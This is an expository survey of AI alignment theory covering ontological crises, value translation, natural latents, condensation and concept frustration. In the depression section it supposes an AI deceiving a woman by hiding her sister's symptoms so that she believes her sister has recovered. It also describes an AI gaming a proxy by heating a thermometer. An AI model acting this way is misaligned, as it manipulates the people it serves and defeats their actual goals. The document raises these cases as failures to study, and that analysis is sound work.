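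$$\sum_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The third column below gives the resulting utilities. The last column gives the utilities under the same map for a different goal, in which each step to the right is worth 1.

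| New square | Matching old square | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each step right is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The observations determine how the ends are matched, because a map that matched the new right end to an old middle square would predict the wrong view. New squares 2 and 4 are each one step from an end, like old squares 2 and 3. The new middle square is two steps from both ends, unlike any old square, so the map splits it between old squares. This makes the predictions somewhat less accurate. A step to the right from the middle square always leads to new square 4, but the translated prediction gives that only a 36% chance and gives the right end about 50%.

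De Blanc's goal translates as most people would expect, and the agent should still stand at the right end. The graded goal translates less well. Steps next to the ends are now worth 1 and steps in the middle only 0.5, although nothing about the corridor suggests they should differ.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors. Even for the corridor, his search found several local optima, and he reported the best of ten runs. In an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader complained that the paper did not explain the choice of KL divergence, which gives different answers depending on which model comes first. Another thought it premature to look for algorithms while so many philosophical questions about ontologies were open.

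A more serious difficulty is that the procedure always returns a map, even when the old states referred to nothing. Suppose a woman's model has two states, one in which her ancestors' ghosts are content and one in which they are restless. Burning incense makes them content, letting it go out makes them restless, and she smells incense only when they are content. The new model also has two states, a smoky room and a clear one, with the same actions and the same smells. The two models have identical structure, so the procedure finds a perfect match, pairing contented ghosts with a smoky room. An AI that carried her values over this way would keep the room full of smoke. A better search would not help, because de Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the states' names. A richer model of ghosts would match less well, but the procedure would still return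 the best-scoring map.

### The diamond maximiser

Ghosts aren't real, but a goal that refers to something real can also be hard to specify. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, gave an example in *Diamond maximizer*, an article on the online reference work Arbital. The task is to specify a program that would create as much diamond as physically possible, given practically unlimited computing power. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. Yudkowsky chose a goal this simple to show that goals can be hard to specify for reasons other than the complexity of human values.

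Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. They restrict their AI to hypotheses in which the universe consists of indivisible atoms, with a number for each type. Their utility function measures diamond by counting type-6 (carbon) atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. The AI then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics, which none of its hypotheses can describe directly. The simplest hypothesis that fits the data is that a gigantic computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the AI's camera. The AI therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer. It is unclear what the AI would do, but its utility function would give no value to real diamonds, because they are made of protons and neutrons rather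 than indivisible atoms.

A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had always been six-proton nuclei, and would keep wanting diamonds. Yudkowsky calls this step *utility rebinding*, and he knew of no formula for it. Even when the step looks obvious, it can involve a choice about values. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the old definition could not distinguish the two. De Blanc's averaging would give them equal value if both mapped to the old type 6, but only because the old model could not represent a preference between them. Yudkowsky compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Once they describe minds in terms of brain regions and abilities, they have to decide how to value an animal with a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language.

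An AI could run into this problem long before it discovered new physics. A practical system would represent the world in terms of wings when designing an aircraft and atoms when doing chemistry, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds early in its development.

A commenter on the article objected that the problem comes from writing the AI's ontology by hand, which seemed a dead end anyway. An AI that learned from experience what "diamond" refers to could use the same method again after its model of physics changed. The commenter added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently given the same response. This is a good reply to the story about type-6 atoms, since nobody writes the ontology of a modern system by hand. It doesn't settle the question about carbon-14, because a learned concept will either include carbon-14 or exclude it, whether or not anybody has thought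 about which is right.

### Depression without a hidden cause

Diamonds have an obvious counterpart in the new physics. Depression, which Demski discusses in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, may have no single counterpart in the AI's model. People talk about depression as though it were one hidden condition that produces insomnia, fatigue, low mood and other symptoms. Many psychologists think it is instead a set of problems that reinforce one another. For instance, someone who sleeps badly is too tired to see friends, becomes lonely, and then sleeps even worse.

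A mind still has good reasons to invent the hidden variable. A full description of how five yes-or-no symptoms occur together takes 31 probabilities. With a single hidden cause it takes only 11, one for how common the condition is and two for each symptom. Demski suggests that brains, like statisticians, adopt latent variables when these fit the data well, shorten the description or speed up the calculation. But anyone who takes such a model literally also accepts a fact beyond the symptoms, that a person either has the condition or doesn't, and people can come to care about that fact.

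Suppose a woman thinks that 10% of people are depressed, and that each of the five symptoms occurs in 80% of depressed people and 10% of others. If her sister has three of the symptoms, she will put the chance of depression at 74%, and if her sister has two, at 7%. An AI that models the links between symptoms directly may know exactly which symptoms the sister has and how each one sustains the others, but its model has no variable for depression to which it could assign a probability.

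Demski rejects two options for the AI. One is to aim to convince the woman that her sister has recovered. The AI could do this by hiding just one of the three symptoms, which would lower the woman's estimate of the probability that her sister is depressed from 74% to 7%. The other is to adopt the woman's model of depression, which would make the AI less useful. It would expect treating the insomnia to remove a symptom but leave the condition untouched, when in the better model treatment might break the cycle.

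A mismatch in concepts can also lead an AI to infer a person's values wrongly. Suppose a woman turns down a sleep treatment for her depressed sister because she thinks it would only mask the problem. An AI that expects the treatment to relieve the depression, and assumes she does too, may conclude that she doesn't mind her sister being depressed. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues showed formally in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) that ignoring a person's concepts can lead to systematic errors of this kind. They propose that an AI infer concepts and values together, and their experiments suggest that people do much the same when they interpret somebody else's actions.

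### A morality built on ghosts

Wentworth's ghost example puzzled some readers, because if there are no ghosts then none of them are unhappy, and the AI seems to have nothing to do. Demski therefore strengthens the example by imagining someone who, like almost everyone she knows, tries to please the ghosts of her ancestors. She justifies honesty, diligence and not murdering her relatives this way, so learning that there are no ghosts would matter a great deal to her.

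Even this need not trouble an AI that knows her well, since her beliefs may already include how she would adjust to the news. So Demski adds that she would not know what to do with herself, and that she doesn't trust whatever reaction she would eventually settle into. He gives three ways in which she might revise her values:

| Revision | What she gives up | What she keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the explanations | References to ghosts | Honesty, diligence, family and the rest, as far as possible |
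| Drop everything that the ghosts justified | Most of her concern for truth, life, family and diligence | Physical pleasure, beauty, dancing outside ceremonies |
| Go through her values one at a time | Those that the belief in ghosts had distorted | Those she would have come to hold anyway |

No fact about the world determines which of these revisions is right. Three people who had each made a different one could agree that there are no ghosts, that incense is only smoke, and that lies tend to damage trust. They would predict the same result for every experiment, so no observation could show that one of them was mistaken. Facts about the woman herself help a little more. An AI might be able to predict which revision she would make if somebody told her today that there are no ghosts, but she distrusts that reaction. The third revision depends on what she would have valued if she had never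 believed in ghosts, and the answer varies with what else one changes about her upbringing.

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, about a person who thinks goodness is whatever God wants and then stops believing in God. The person could despair of goodness, look for the nearest thing to God and obey that, or return to the moral feelings they had before they adopted the theory and apply those to the world as they now understand it. Someone who had fully settled on any of these would see no reason to change, so the person can't choose between them just by trying to be consistent.

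He prefers going back to the feelings. He thinks people should, by default, go on valuing something after learning that it consists of smaller parts. Someone who valued warmth for its own sake, for example, should still value it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He offers this rule as an appeal to undecided people, not as something science could establish. He also gives a reason to hesitate before discarding a moral theory that grew out of a factual mistake. Christian theology seems to have helped produce the opposition to slavery, and someone who doesn't share the theology would still not want to lose that opposition. But he also suggests that most explicit moral theories are incoherent, evil or both, so an AI that tried to preserve them all might end up with a mess.

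Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, doubts that losing the ghosts would do so much damage. He thinks of human values as many separate influences on decisions, which he calls *shards*. If a few of them depend on ghosts, those few stop mattering when the person learns that ghosts aren't real, but the rest, such as her desire to protect her family, continue as before. Turner accepts that one could invent a mind in which most values depend on a single variable, but he doesn't find this very worrying.

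This is plausible for most people. The reason someone gives for being honest is often not what keeps her honest, and in that case she will probably make something like the first revision without much effort. Demski stipulated a person for whom this isn't true, so his case is possible but perhaps rare. Turner's reply helps less with depression, because the woman still has that concept and cares about it, while the AI lacks it. The reply also doesn't cover an AI whose concepts differ from hers almost everywhere. Demski's main worry is that few of the things people value, including happiness and even people themselves, are basic features of reality, so an AI might predict the world well without representing any of them.

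Charlie Steiner thinks we needn't conclude so much from the ghost example. Suppose a person lights incense for ghosts. An AI that knows there are no ghosts may see no reason to keep lighting it. But the person may also have lit it to fit in with the neighbours or because they like the smell, and some of those motives look like values worth respecting.

### Translation or trusted estimates

Wentworth proposes that the AI treat our world-model and its own as two languages, look for the most faithful translation between them, and pursue the translated values. Where a concept has no counterpart, the translation should return an error rather than a wrong answer. He expects errors to be fairly rare because he thinks different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts, a claim that later theorems partly support. He admits that there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors that do occur.

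For the ghosts, an error is a much better result than a room full of smoke. The AI learns from the error that this part of the woman's values has no counterpart, though not which of the three revisions to apply. The result for depression is less clear, because the word could be translated as "at least three of the five symptoms" or as "symptoms that keep one another going". If a man sleeps badly because of a new baby, is tired after flu and has no friends nearby because he has just moved house, he is depressed according to the first translation but not the second. An error would be wrong here, since the word plainly refers to something. But the AI has to choose between the translations, and the woman's model doesn't contain the distinction it would need.

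Demski thinks translation is close to the right answer but has two objections. He wants the AI to fail gracefully when there is no good translation, and he would like this to follow from the definition of its goal rather than from an extra rule. He also sees no strong reason for the woman to want a translation. She wants her sister to get better, and for that she needs an AI whose judgement about depression she has reason to trust.

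He therefore proposes that an AI should pursue a person's values using models that, according to the person's own beliefs, track what she cares about. In the woman's model, her sister's depression has a true value that she can't observe, but she can still have beliefs about how closely the AI's estimates follow it. Those estimates must correlate with the true value as she conceives of it, not with her own estimate, because an AI that aimed to agree with her could do so by fooling her.

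She can also believe that the AI tracks depression better than she does. Demski compares this to meeting a psychiatrist who won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. Suppose she thinks that she is right 80% of the time and the psychiatrist 95%, that their errors are independent, and that each case she is asked about has a 50% chance of being depression. When they disagree, she should think there is about an 83% chance that the psychiatrist is right. She can think this without understanding the psychiatrist's theory or giving up her own concept of depression.

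This works better than translation for depression. The woman can trust an AI that models depression as linked symptoms, even if the model is too detailed for her to hold in her head, and her standards for a good judge of depression give the AI some guidance about cases like the man with the new baby. But if the hidden variable doesn't exist, she has nothing outside her beliefs to check her trust against. Demski accepts this, and says it is up to people to decide what counts as a more accurate model of such a variable. The AI can then earn her trust by being persuasive. She can look for signs of this in its design, as Demski suggests, but she may not be able to recognise them.

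The ghost case is harder for his proposal. While the woman still believes in ghosts, she may sincerely think a medium tracks their moods, and an AI that used the medium's reports would meet the condition as stated. After she stops believing, no model can track the ghosts for her. The AI would have to fall back on how people think they *ought* to revise their values, as Demski suggested in his reply to Wentworth, and help her think it through. He also allows that the AI might drop the hidden variable if her standards supported that. This gives her a way to reach an answer, but it assumes her standards are definite enough to yield one.

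Wentworth praised Demski's proposal and said he had reached a similar point himself, because something like it seems necessary at some level. He disagrees mainly with the suggestion that there is no general way to find correspondences, and he hopes translation can solve most of the problem before anyone has to consult a person's standards.

### Starting from the person's own beliefs

Demski's idea of starting from the beliefs that people would endorse on reflection is less risky than it sounds, because an AI can start from someone's beliefs and still reach different conclusions. Suppose the woman is 99% sure that there are ghosts, and the AI then gathers evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if there are none. Starting from her prior, it will put the probability of ghosts at about 9%. Evidence would have no effect only if her prior were exactly 100%. However, the AI can't use this calculation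 to work out what she should value in a world without ghosts, unless her prior covers that as well.

Kosoy, who reviewed Wentworth's post, agrees that the AI should use the person's prior but notices a puzzle. If the person already acts almost optimally given her beliefs, an AI with the same beliefs seems unable to do better. Kosoy answers that the AI can observe and do different things from the person. In particular, it can use a programmable computer, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses than the person can.

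Kosoy also sketches a utility function that still applies when the world-model changes. It starts from a fixed coarse model, which contains the states the person cares about and assigns each one a value. The coarse model is deliberately vague about how these states come about, giving a range of permitted probabilities instead of a single number. Every hypothesis about the world must then be a *refinement* of the coarse model. A refinement can add any amount of detail, provided that it maps each detailed state to a coarse state and its predictions stay within the permitted ranges.

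For example, a coarse model might contain only "the child is well" and "the child is ill", with the probability that an ill child recovers within a month somewhere between 10% and 100%. One hypothesis explains illness by an imbalance of bodily fluids and another by bacteria, and each includes its own account of which bodily conditions count as being ill. When the evidence favours bacteria, the parent's goal doesn't have to be redefined, because the new theory already connects those conditions to "ill". De Blanc's agent, by contrast, has to look for the connection after the old model has failed.

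Depression fits this scheme fairly well. The coarse states could be "depressed" and "not depressed", and one hypothesis could posit a hidden condition while another posits linked symptoms. But the linked-symptoms hypothesis can have two versions, one that counts anybody with three symptoms as depressed and one that counts only people whose symptoms sustain one another. Both versions describe the same physical world and predict the same observations, so no evidence can separate them. Kosoy lists ambiguity between hypotheses that predict the same observations as an open question for the approach.

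In the ghost example, the fixed model becomes a problem. If its only states are "ancestors content" and "ancestors restless", then every hypothesis, including the true one, has to assign each state of a ghostless world to one or the other. Depending on the assignment, the AI might promote honesty within the family or fill the house with smoke. The coarse model could include a third state, "there are no ancestors to please", but someone would have to decide in advance how good that state is and what else matters in it, and Demski's ghost-believer doesn't yet know.

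## When concepts are guaranteed to translate between minds

Two thermometers hang in a room and always show the same whole number of degrees. Alice thinks that both respond to the temperature of the room, which she can't observe directly. Bob thinks that a hidden wire makes the second thermometer copy the first. As long as they only watch, they make the same predictions, so they can't tell from the readings who is right. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the idea that models with very different internal structures can make the same predictions about everything observable. This *indeterminacy* is a problem for Wentworth's plan to translate a person's values into an AI's terms, because an AI might predict the world perfectly without having any variable that corresponds to that person's concepts.

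People nevertheless understand each other fairly well. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. These are far too few to single out one meaning from all the possible ones, so a baby must have narrowed down the candidates before she hears the word. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, much of this narrowing comes from the structure of the environment. Many kinds of mind, including AI systems, would then arrive at roughly the same concepts by learning to predict the same world.

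In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considers what would follow if the hypothesis failed completely. If human concepts had no faithful translation into an AI's terms, nobody could give the AI human values. It could not reliably follow instructions either, since it would have no way to represent what the words mean. People could not even make it *corrigible* (roughly, willing to accept correction), unless corrigibility were such a natural concept that a very alien AI would have it.

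### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her concept has a counterpart in Bob's model without knowing how his model works. They consider two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which might be two parts of the world or one part at two different times. Alice and Bob have to agree on how likely every combination of observations is:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^A] = P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^B]$$

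Here $M^A$ and $M^B$ are their models, which can differ on everything else in the world and have completely different latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$.

A latent variable *mediates* between the observables if they are independent given its value:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

For example, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the exact states of the molecules in two well-separated chunks of a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a sealed container. Someone who doesn't know the temperature can learn about one chunk by measuring the other, because if the molecules in one are moving fast, those in the other probably are too. Temperature is a mediator because someone who already knows it learns almost nothing more about the second chunk from the first.

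A latent variable is *redundant* if each observable determines it without help from the other:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph. Anyone can work out the colour from any small patch of the bicycle. But colour may not be a mediator, since two patches can also share other features, such as the lighting.

Something useless can meet either condition alone. A complete list of every molecule's state mediates between the chunks of gas, but it summarises nothing. A constant, such as the number 7, is redundant across any observables. A *natural latent* has to meet both conditions, so it contains everything that links the observables and can be worked out from any one of them. The temperature of the gas comes very close, because each chunk also gives almost the same estimate of it.

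### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent over the same observables. The exact case has a short proof. Let $\Lambda$ be a mediator and $\Lambda'$ a redundant latent, and fix a value of $\Lambda$. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are then independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But both equal $\Lambda'$, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. Each value of $\Lambda$ therefore allows only one value of $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$. Intuitively, the mediator must include whatever the two observables have in common, and a redundant latent contains only that shared information.

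Now suppose that Alice's latent is natural. Bob can use any mediator, meaning any latent that accounts for everything that links the two observables. Alice's latent is redundant because it is natural, so it must be a function of Bob's. She can be sure of this without knowing anything else about his model.

Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because once he knows $X_1$, $X_2$ adds no information about it. If Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob might use, it must be a function of $X_1$. By the same argument it must be a function of $X_2$, so it is redundant. Wentworth and Lorell already assume that it is a mediator, so it is a natural latent.

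Bob's thermometer story is an example of this choice. His model leaves out the room's temperature, and his only variable is the reading on the first thermometer. But Alice's variable, the temperature to the nearest degree, is a function of that reading. If both agents use natural latents, each one's latent is a function of the other's, so the two contain the same information, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

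The theorem also bears on what de Blanc called ontological crises, in which an agent replaces its model with a better one. If the old model made correct predictions about two parts of the world and its concept was a natural latent over them, any new theory that explains the link between those parts must contain enough information to recover the concept. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this result to check whether their concepts are likely to survive a change of theory.

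Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect a mind to use natural latents, though none of this proves that it will. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so a system that can pass only a little information from its observations to its predictions will tend to keep it. It is also the largest possible redundant latent, so a system that can't rely on any single input will tend to track it.

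### A coin flipped in two batches

Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, so the theorem would be of little use if small errors ruined it. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors with *entropy*, the average number of bits it takes to specify a variable's value. A redundancy error of $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ means that someone who sees only one of the observables needs at most that many more bits to work out the latent. If the mediation error is $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$, then

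$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

where the left side is the uncertainty about the redundant latent that remains for someone who knows the mediator.

In their example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The bias is an exact mediator, because the two batches are independent given the bias. The majority result is nearly redundant, since both batches will have the same majority unless the coin is very close to fair.

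Someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Roughly, this is because a thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the majority is in real doubt only for the 6% or so of possible coins whose bias is that close to one half. For those coins, the uncertainty is roughly one bit. The theorem then implies that, given the bias, the remaining uncertainty about the first majority is at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, well within the bound.

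The majority is not a natural latent. "Mostly heads" doesn't distinguish a coin that lands heads 55% of the time from one that lands heads 95% of the time, and knowing which it is would help predict the other batch. The bias comes much closer, since it mediates exactly and both batches give nearly the same estimate of it. But this depends on treating each batch as a single observable. One flip reveals very little about the bias, so the bias is far from redundant across 2,000 separate flips. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping many small observations into a few large ones.

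### Limits of the guarantee

Many sets of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of $X_1$ always equals some function of $X_2$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given that shared value. Even approximate natural latents have demanding requirements, and *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* describes natural latents as finicky to find. In the version of the earlier example with a single hidden condition, depression is not a natural latent, even approximately. It is a mediator, because the five symptoms are independent of one another given the condition. But someone who observes only one symptom should put the chance of depression at 47%, so no single symptom comes close to determining it. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that another mind's model will contain anything equivalent.

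The concept of a dog also fails this condition if the observables are single atoms, because an atom from a dog could just as easily have come from a cat. Larger pieces of the dog are better observables, particularly if they contain DNA. Theorists also use a *weak* natural latent, which must be recoverable from all the observables but one, whichever one is missing, rather than from each one alone. That condition is probably too loose, because people can recognise a dog from far fewer of its atoms.

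The agents also have to agree about the observables, and a person and a much more capable AI may not. J. Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, argues that the theorems don't apply to a superintelligent AI at all, because it would predict the world better than people do. That goes too far, since the agents only have to agree about the chosen observables, and a better theory usually agrees with an older one wherever the older one worked. For example, relativity gives nearly the same answers as Newton's theory at everyday speeds. The objection is much more convincing for situations that people predict badly, and an AI that greatly changes the world will create many of those.

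Another gap is that the theorem covers what the agents expect to observe, but not what they think would happen if somebody intervened. This matters even when their expectations match completely. Suppose Alice asks Bob to make the room warmer. In his model, her variable translates into the reading on the first thermometer, which he can raise by holding a match under it. A concept can therefore translate perfectly and still become a bad target once an AI acts on the translation. Manheim and Garrabrant call this mechanism causal Goodhart. More varied observations would help. The first time Alice and Bob saw someone heat one thermometer, their predictions would differ, and Bob would have to give up his wire or add to his model.

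Finally, the guarantee is only that a translation exists, and agents may not know what it is. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to talk still have to work out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but human concepts overlap and come in hierarchies. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, deals with whole systems of latent variables. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors bring one or more questions from a fixed list, and clerks look up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Material that two answers share should go in its own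 notebook with both tags, because otherwise a clerk who gets both questions has to fetch it twice.

Ordinary compression minimises the length of the whole collection, and someone may have to unpack the whole result to answer even one question. Condensation instead rewards splitting the information into parts that are useful on their own.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. One coin flip picks a topic, either animals or tools. Three more flips each pick a word, which is "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The four flips make four bits of information. The table compares how many bits a clerk has to read under three filing systems.

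| Question | Fewest bits possible | Each word stored separately | Topic tagged for all three words | Topic tagged only for words 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is word 1? | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| What are words 1 and 2? | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| What are words 2 and 3? | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| What are all three words? | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Storing each word separately repeats the topic in every notebook. In the last column, the notebook for word 1 needs its own copy of the topic, so the clerk reads the topic twice whenever a visitor asks about word 1 and another word. Only the system that stores the topic once and tags it for all three words reaches the minimum every time.

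Eisenstat proved that if two systems come close to the minimum for every set of questions, their concepts approximately match. More precisely, a concept in one system, together with all the broader concepts above it, nearly determines the corresponding group in the other. In a 2026 talk, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, he suggested that this kind of result might explain why different neural networks learn representations that correspond to one another and to human concepts.

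Gillen and Chiang (2026) showed in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result. In Kirchner's example, the topic is a natural latent because any one of the words reveals it and the words are independent given the topic. Condensation also includes the information that belongs to only one word, and can handle many concepts that apply to different groups of observations.

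It also has similar limits. In a perfect condensation, each observation must determine every latent variable that contributes to it, and for some data even an approximate condensation is impossible. Demski notes that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and finds the system of tags artificial. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat calls for less contrived examples than his own, in which each observation combines rolls of several biased dice. His strongest results require concepts to differ clearly in what they apply to. This may exclude ordinary concepts such as a tree and its branches, because a sample that misses a large branch may not be enough to infer the tree's shape.

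Both systems also have to answer the same questions. Demski interprets these as the questions that matter to whoever is building the system, so a person and an AI with different interests might both organise their knowledge efficiently but still end up with different concepts.

### Shared concepts in neural networks

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a high degree of convergence already exists in practice. Researchers have found apparent representations of human-interpretable concepts inside neural networks. Engineers can merge separately trained networks, or graft parts of one onto another, and the result works. A 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggests that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

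Wentworth and Lorell mention this evidence only briefly, and it is weaker than it looks as support for a claim about minds in general. Merged networks are often fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so their similarity is unsurprising. Natural latents are also particular to an environment, and *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* points out that language models have mostly observed text written by people, not the physical world. The models may have picked up human concepts because people use those concepts throughout that text. An AI that learned mainly from other data might share fewer of them.

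Kirchner ran early tests of condensation on small language models. He compared features from a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's activity into many features with only a few active at a time, with those from *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activity varies most. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder's features achieved 86% of the possible savings over storing every item separately, well ahead of PCA. The autoencoder also did better on 50,000 eight-word openings of children's stories.

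PCA did better than the autoencoder when the network had to recognise which of 50 words had appeared earlier. The autoencoder had split this one concept into features such as "word 1 is gym", each of which was active only about 2% of the time. So the concepts researchers find in a network depend partly on the tools they use. Kirchner did not test Eisenstat's main claim, that two good ways of organising the same data will agree. He suggests training two autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing their concepts.

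Even when a network has counterparts of human concepts, these may be related in ways people don't expect. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by her distance to each pole. She expects that getting closer to one pole will always take her further from the other. But if she dives into the ocean, she gets closer to both. She has no concept of depth, and changing her depth changes the two distances in a way that conflicts with the relationship she expects between them.

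Parisini and colleagues call this *concept frustration*. To measure it, they train a network to make a prediction and represent each concept as a direction in the network's activity. Let $Z_{12}$ be the similarity between two concepts that people have named, and let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the similarity of each to a third direction that the network uses but nobody has named. The three are frustrated if

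$$\mathrm{sign}(Z_{12}) \neq \mathrm{sign}(S_1 S_2)$$

For the traveller, the two distances oppose each other, so $Z_{12}$ is negative. Depth opposes both, so $S_1 S_2$ is positive. The similarities have to give more weight to directions that affect the prediction. In 50 simulations each of a flat and a round Earth, the weighted measure showed more frustration for the round one ($p$ = 0.005), while an unweighted measure did not reliably distinguish the two ($p$ = 0.12).

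The researchers also built models that can predict only through named concepts. Across 600 simulated datasets, these models were significantly less accurate when the missing concept was frustrating than when it reinforced the named concepts. An unrestricted network did about equally well in both cases, so the prediction task itself was no harder in the frustrating case.

They then tried two real tasks. The first was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the named concepts and sentiment intensity left out. The second was to tell gulls from terns in photographs by their white upperparts and gull-like shape, with wing pattern left out. In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the other two. But each $p$-value was 0.049, from ten overlapping splits of a single dataset, and the researchers had picked concepts they already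 knew to be in conflict. These results are only weak evidence that the method would discover a missing concept by itself.

A person could easily make the traveller's mistake about things she values. For example, she may think that privacy and safety always come at each other's expense, while an AI knows of a third factor that improves both. Translating the two concepts correctly would not correct her belief, and she may have formed her preferences based on it.

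### Whether values are concepts of this kind

In January 2025, Wentworth argued that most goals make sense only if certain patterns exist in the world. A farmer might want his newest hen to be third in the pecking order. This goal makes sense because hens form a roughly linear order, in which a hen that pecks a second hen also pecks the hens below it. If his hens pecked each other in circles, there would be no third place, and he would have to make them form an order or reconsider why he wanted this. The goal would still make sense if the pattern had a few exceptions, or if a biologist could describe the flock in more basic terms, just as gases still have temperatures even though physicists can describe the molecules.

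For human values, Wentworth thinks the relevant pattern is in the brain. He and Lorell suggest that the brain receives a stream of reward signals and tries to explain it compactly by assigning values to things in its environment. For example, if a person keeps getting rewards around friends, and nothing else the brain already values explains them, the brain will assign some value to friendship. Wentworth regards this as a rough model that researchers could test in principle. If it is badly wrong, he thinks it probably doesn't make sense to talk about human values in the way he means. This is close to Steiner's objection that there may be no exact set of values for a proxy to approximate.

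Yudkowsky expects value concepts to translate much worse than physical ones. He would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of an electron inside an AI, because electrons are part of the environment it has to predict. But the boundaries of some other concepts depend on the mind that uses them, and he calls these concepts *reflective*. For example, how easy a proof is to understand depends on the reader. An AI that doesn't experience effort might have no concept of an easy proof and instead sort problems by which methods work on them. Yudkowsky thinks that human values are heavily reflective.

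Wentworth partly agrees. Much of what people value concerns their own experiences and their control over their own futures. But he replies that an AI might still need a concept like "easy for a human to understand" to predict humans. The concept would be about people, and the AI would not apply it to itself or care about it, but designers could still point to it.

On this reply, human values are natural latents over human behaviour, if they are natural latents at all, and the redundancy condition is hard to meet there. A strong and constant concern, such as a parent's love for a child, may show in almost any week of the parent's life. But the choices of the woman who phoned her sister don't show how much she cares about a distant stranger, so an AI could predict everything she does without representing that value. The AI could also find the wrong concept, because what people approve of may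 be just as natural a concept as what is good for them, and the two will be hard to tell apart wherever people judge well.

Bostock doubts that good is a simple natural concept. To Bostock, people who believe they have found a simple one, such as those who would fill the universe with pleasure, seem to leave out much of what matters. Bostock considers human values extremely complex and does not trust an AI that favours simple explanations to find them. This is a reasonable worry about how an AI would learn, but a complex concept can still be natural. An animal's genome can be billions of letters long, yet it is highly redundant across cells because nearly every cell contains a whole copy.

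In *Dialogue*, an exchange about whether good is a natural abstraction, one participant claims that neither people nor language models have discovered such a concept yet. On this view, moral intuitions and moral theories work only close to ordinary experience and fail badly outside it, whereas someone who had found the concept should be able to say, for example, which constitutions are strictly better than others. The other participant is more hopeful and thinks that finding more coherent explanations makes alignment much easier than it had seemed.

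Some concepts might translate between humans but not between all minds. If human moral instincts are adaptations to living in large groups of mostly unrelated people, different cultures may well share a concept of good that an intelligent species descended from ants would lack. An AI that had to predict human societies might then learn the human concept. But what it learned would be most reliable for the kinds of society it had observed, and much less reliable for new kinds that a powerful AI might create.

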